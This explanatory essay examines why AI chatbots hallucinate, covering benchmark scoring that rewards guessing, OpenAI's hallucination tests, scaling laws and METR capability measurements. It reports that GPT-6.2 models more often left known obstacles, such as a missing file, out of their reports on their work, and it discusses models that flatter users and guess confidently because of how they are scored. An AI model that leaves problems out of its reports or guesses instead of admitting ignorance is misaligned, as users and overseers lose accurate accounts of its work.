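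It is also unclear what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no standard of truth apart from the training text. In that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Kalai and colleagues' later theory can count actual falsehoods as errors, but it assumes that the training text has none. Real text contains many mistakes, which a model can copy, so they expect real error rates to be higher.

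Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to the goal of the first stage of training, whereas Axios blamed the guessing of one word after another. They note that people also speak one word at a time, and their proof applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of a text, however it produces its sentences. Their account suggests that a different training goal could reduce errors.

### Why tests reward guessing

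Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the industry's tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank an abstention below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination.

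They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, because its own formula gives 3.) A model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points if it answers.

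| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, 75% rule | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0 |

At 60% confidence, guessing gains points on average under ordinary grading but loses them under the new rule. This can greatly change how models rank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and would guess one in five of the rest correctly. The first leaves the other 30 unanswered and scores 70 under either system. The second guesses, getting 6 more right and 24 wrong. It leads with 76 under ordinary grading, but the 75% rule deducts 72 points for its wrong answers, leaving it with 4.

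Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They also point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since ordinary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing conclusive.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmark scores are the main reason chatbots still give confident guesses. Companies choose their own training rewards and could penalize wrong answers today, however public leaderboards score them. The rule also requires good calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep guessing and losing points. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the base model was well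 calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version with further training was less so. This suggests that Axios' "elusive goal" is elusive at least partly because of how companies train their products.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and otherwise said "I don't know," would never hallucinate, but it would be nearly useless. They cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. So Axios' "inevitability" is too strong for any single answer, since a model can decline to give it, but it is much closer to the truth for a chatbot that customers expect to answer almost everything.

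### What OpenAI reports about its newest models

Error rates and abstention rates for current models are hard to find for the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model it released in September 2026, still reports results on two of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. On one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 57.2% with tools. The table doesn't show how much of the other 42.8% was wrong answers and how much was abstentions. Under the 75% rule, the score for 100 questions would be +57 if the rest were all abstentions and −71 if they were all errors.

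The same post gives a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark seems to measure misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as what tools it has, rather than factual errors in general. OpenAI describes a test of such claims and reports a threefold improvement, which matches these two numbers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI gave the new model ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then checked whether its answer contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warns that these are unusually hard cases, so the error rates are much higher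 than in everyday use.

Another test is directly relevant to whether models admit ignorance. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search, but disabled the search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

A later release partly reversed that progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found in November 2026 that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* attributes the finding to two tests, in which the models more often failed to mention, for example, that a file was missing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A model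 that doesn't mention a missing file misleads the user but may not state anything false, so a count of factual errors could miss the problem.

OpenAI ran all these tests on its own products and designed most of the tests, though not Humanity's Last Exam. The results are somewhat more credible because OpenAI published a bad one, but they are better evidence of a trend across its models than of how often any of them misleads an ordinary user.

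### Selling invention as a feature

The third option was to accept that chatbots make things up and sell them as aids to creativity instead of sources of knowledge. Farquhar told Axios that what causes hallucinations may be just what a user wants when writing fiction. But Axios warned that such a product would have a much smaller market than the industry expected, which would be "unpalatable" to investors who had already put in billions.

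Investors evidently kept expecting the larger market. Axios' *Downside of a digital yes-man* (2025) cited figures from the data company PitchBook that put AI startups' share of venture capital in the first half of 2025 at 53% worldwide and 64% in the United States. These figures reflect investors' hopes rather than customers' spending. Even very large revenues wouldn't refute Axios' warning, because the companies never limited themselves to creative uses. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra for professional work, with endorsements from a trading firm and a legal software company. Revenue from professional uses can't show how much people would pay for a chatbot that openly makes things up.

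In June 2025, Axios argued that commercial pressure also slows the first two remedies. AI makers would like fewer hallucinations, but they don't want to slow down while they compete for users, benchmark scores and attention. To raise money for the next big model, they have to keep making bigger promises, and talk of unreliability undercuts them. Tim Sanders, an executive fellow at Harvard Business School and a vice president at the software marketplace G2, told Axios that chatbots could show how confident they are in an answer, but that companies have no real incentive to add this. He said that "accuracy costs money" and that "being helpful drives adoption."

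Users' preferences can have the same effect. Axios reported that developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, and that people like flattery. There is a limit to how much flattery users will accept, since OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after they complained about it. Professional customers may want something different from casual ones. The legal software company that endorsed GPT-6 Astra praised it for pointing out unsupported assumptions. An endorsement in a launch post is advertising, but it suggests that OpenAI thinks some buyers will pay for caution.

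Sanders did not think the problem should slow adoption. He told Axios that "we should be using [genAI] twice as much" as people then did, and that hallucinations would worry users less if they understood that the software makes predictions and doesn't verify facts. His employer runs a marketplace for software, so he is hardly neutral. Still, his argument is reasonable for work where a mistake does little harm or is easy to spot. A programmer can run the code, and someone who wants ten ideas for a party can ignore the bad ones. For everything else he recommends "trust, but verify", which leaves the checking to the user.

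## Whether larger models will fix the problem

Users would have less to check if the next generation of models made fewer mistakes. For years, the industry's main way to get a better model was to build a bigger one. Booth (2024), writing in TIME, traces the idea to 2017, when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and computing power improved AI systems predictably. *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024), published by Axios on 13 November, reported fears that this strategy was reaching its limits.

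The Information and Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees expected Orion, the company's next flagship model, to improve less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported setbacks at Google and Anthropic, and a column in the Taipei Times (2024) cited its report that Orion was not much better at coding than GPT-4. The columnist wrote "they would say that" of executives at all three companies who had told him or her that progress was not slowing.

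Axios gave reasons to expect a limit to scaling. Computing power is expensive and uses a lot of electricity, and developers had already used most of the good text available for training. Training on synthetic data, which AI itself generates, had "yet to prove dependable". Axios compared scaling to Moore's law, the prediction that chip performance would double every 18 months to two years. That pace also reached a limit, though only after decades, and chipmakers then turned to new materials and new kinds of lithography.

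The comparison is less gloomy than it sounds, since computers kept getting faster. Axios also added a caveat that engineers look for another strategy when one stops working. Its examples included o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which spends more computation on each answer. The article has no byline, and the newsletter again lists Rosenberg as one of two editors.

People in this debate tend to confuse three claims: that scaling will stall, that scaling alone will not end hallucination, and that AI progress will stall. Axios thought scaling might stall but left room for progress by other routes, and its article doesn't mention hallucination. Gary Marcus, a critic whom Axios cited, writes in *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well* that people still cannot trust language models and that scaling "probably won't cure these problems". He could be right even if neither scaling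 nor AI progress stalls.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in a test text, and average the results. A probability of 20% gives 1.61 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69, so a lower loss means better predictions.

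Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the model's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The researchers estimated E at 1.69 and the other constants at A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

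Increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides the size term by 10^0.34, which cuts it by about 54%, and leaves E unchanged. The table starts from a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Size term | Data term | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times the parameters | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.89 |
| 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

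The last row needs roughly 100 times the computing power of the first, for a 6% reduction in loss. Another tenfold increase in parameters would reduce loss by only about 0.02, less than half as much as the previous one did. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so they don't show that it has broken down. The formula also accounts for Axios' worry about data. If developers run out of text, the data term stays at 0.163 however large they make the model.

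### Why better prediction is not the same as truth

A lower loss means a model's predictions match the text more closely, whether or not the text is true, so it can lower its loss by repeating a popular myth.

Rare facts also have little effect on a model's average loss. Suppose a biography of 1,000 tokens contains one birthday, counted as a single token. A model that hasn't learned the date can at best spread its probability evenly over 365 days, for a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, on that token. Learning the date would lower the average loss by about 0.006. The model would gain more by lowering the loss on every other token by 0.01, through better grammar or a closer imitation of the author's style. A larger model also cannot learn a birthday that is missing from its training text, which is the case Kalai and colleagues used to explain errors in base models.

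E measures how unpredictable text is, which isn't the same as a minimum rate of hallucination. Much of that unpredictability is harmless, such as whether a writer chooses "big" or "large". A model that is very unsure of a birthday can also say so. The scaling law doesn't cover what a model does with its uncertainty, so it can't be used to determine whether hallucination is inevitable.

Developers mostly shape a model's honesty in later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss describes the raw model, before reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers and teaches it, among other things, to be honest. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point even though he considers loss an excellent research tool.

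### Whether scaling stalled

When Axios wrote its article, outsiders could only guess at the loss of OpenAI's models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 and proposed loss as a shared measure that AI companies could use in safety standards.

The figures partly support the 2024 reports. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that there was little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and predicted text better. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was Orion, the model at the centre of the worry about scaling. A bigger model could therefore still lower the loss, even if many users found the improvement disappointing.

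Pretraining loss then began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous three years.

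The cause is less clear. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the earlier plateau reflected one company's difficulties more than a limit of the method, and the recent pace may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the graph can't show whether the models have become better at biography or law.

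Still, the prediction that scaling would stall has held up poorly. A curve that Kaplan published in December 2026 shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. Axios was right that the returns were disappointing at the time, but models could not have improved in 2026 if scaling had reached a permanent limit.

### Errors in larger and reasoning models

GPT-4.5 also allows a rough test of whether size reduces factual errors. In its launch post, OpenAI gave results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, got 38.2% right and 61.8% wrong, while GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right and 37.1% wrong.

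That is a large improvement, and it is evidence that scaling helps reduce hallucination. But GPT-4.5 still failed to give the right answer to 37.5% of the questions, and it guessed on nearly all of those, leaving only 0.4% of the full set unanswered. The larger model made fewer errors because it had learned more facts, and it was hardly any more likely to decline to answer when it lacked the right one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, since OpenAI changed other parts of the training between the two models.

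OpenAI's safety report for o3, published in April 2025, showed mixed results for reasoning models, which might be expected to do better because they can check their own work before answering. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while the newer o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones.

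If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. In that case, the two models rank differently under the two grading methods that Kalai and colleagues compared.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Score per 100 questions, ordinary grading | Score per 100 questions, 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47 | −1 |
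| o3 | 59% | 33% | 59 | −40 |

o3 was the better model by the usual measure, but a user who wanted to rely on answers about people without checking them would have been better off with o1. Neither result is strong evidence about mathematics or programming, where o3 was a clear advance. Longer reasoning helps most when the model can test an intermediate step. A model that doesn't know where somebody was born can't work it out by reasoning for longer, unless it can search.

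These results are now dated, and OpenAI has since reported substantially fewer factual errors in its newer models. The older results still support Marcus' narrower point, because scaling up reduced errors without eliminating them, and a more capable successor could hallucinate twice as often on the same test.

### AI progress did not stall

Reasoning models, one of the alternatives Axios had named, turned out to matter a great deal. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a measure of capability. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This method also got around part of the shortage of human text, because in mathematics and programming a model can generate its own attempts and software can check which ones succeed.

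Predictions that AI progress would hit a wall returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and several publications called it a disappointment. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that they compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Some of the tests they used also left little room for improvement, since a model that already scores 86% can't gain another 42 percentage points.

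METR's time horizon avoids that ceiling, at least until models can complete nearly all the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first measure how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures and find the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and the model usually finishes much faster.

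The figures for the GPT models below come from Obsolete, and those for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |

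The horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took somewhat less time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

AI progress sped up, and most forecasters had expected too little of it. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics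 test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Individual forecasts need more care. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between. Estimates for the longest tasks are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

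### Tasks that software can check

The rapid progress is weaker evidence about hallucination than it might seem. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Much real work has neither, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. A success rate of 50% is also far below what anyone would accept for a legal citation. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% reliability, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks.

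METR has been adding tasks that are harder to score to its tests. In one new test, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) had found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks no public model had solved before, but made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research project. Models still lag on hard-to-score tasks, though Kinniment and colleagues report improvement there too.

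In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. Two of the three wrote the 2022 essay that called ChatGPT a bullshit generator. They now call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do.

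Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from requests nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses, but it is hard to explain all of a 33-fold difference that way.

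Answers to factual questions are harder to check than code but easier to check than philosophy. A person can look up a birthday or a court case, so developers can reward correct answers, but each check needs a trustworthy source and often some human time. Running a program to see if it works takes much less effort. That difference plausibly explains why models became excellent at programming while they were still inventing facts about public figures, though nobody has tested this directly.

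### Rosenberg's archive of his own articles

Rosenberg came across this difference himself, as he described in a July 2026 post. For three years he had tried to get AI to do one small job, which was to save the 600 or more articles he had written for Axios to his own computer. The Axios site lists them only five at a time. He began asking ChatGPT in 2023, then Claude and other tools, and they "failed miserably for a long time". The tools kept improving and could eventually produce the code, but he would still have had to set up the programming software and manage the debugging, which was the work he wanted to avoid.

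Rosenberg finally got his archive with Glaze, a tool that builds Mac apps from plain requests. The first version took 20 minutes and didn't work. He described each problem in ordinary language, for example that the app had found all the web addresses but no article text, and Glaze fixed them one by one over about an hour of debugging. He had to tick the site's "human verification" box himself, and he noted uneasily that the same tool could copy other people's work on a large scale.

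Rosenberg remained sceptical of the industry's larger promises, complaining that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, is always two years away. He also dismissed benchmarks and preferred to judge AI by "everyday accomplishments". His complaint about dates is reasonable, and it is compatible with Todd's finding that most forecasters expected too little progress. AI products can improve faster than outsiders predict even if the industry keeps missing its date for artificial general intelligence.

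Rosenberg's single success after three years of failure shows that someone without a programming setup could now get this job done. The result is useful evidence because he had tried repeatedly and had no wish to flatter the technology. It can't show how often such attempts succeed, or whether better models or Glaze's decision to make only Mac apps explains the success. The task also suited the tool, because Rosenberg could see at once when the text was missing and knew what the articles should look like, having written them. He might not have noticed if the app had silently skipped a dozen of the 600, and his post doesn't mention a count.
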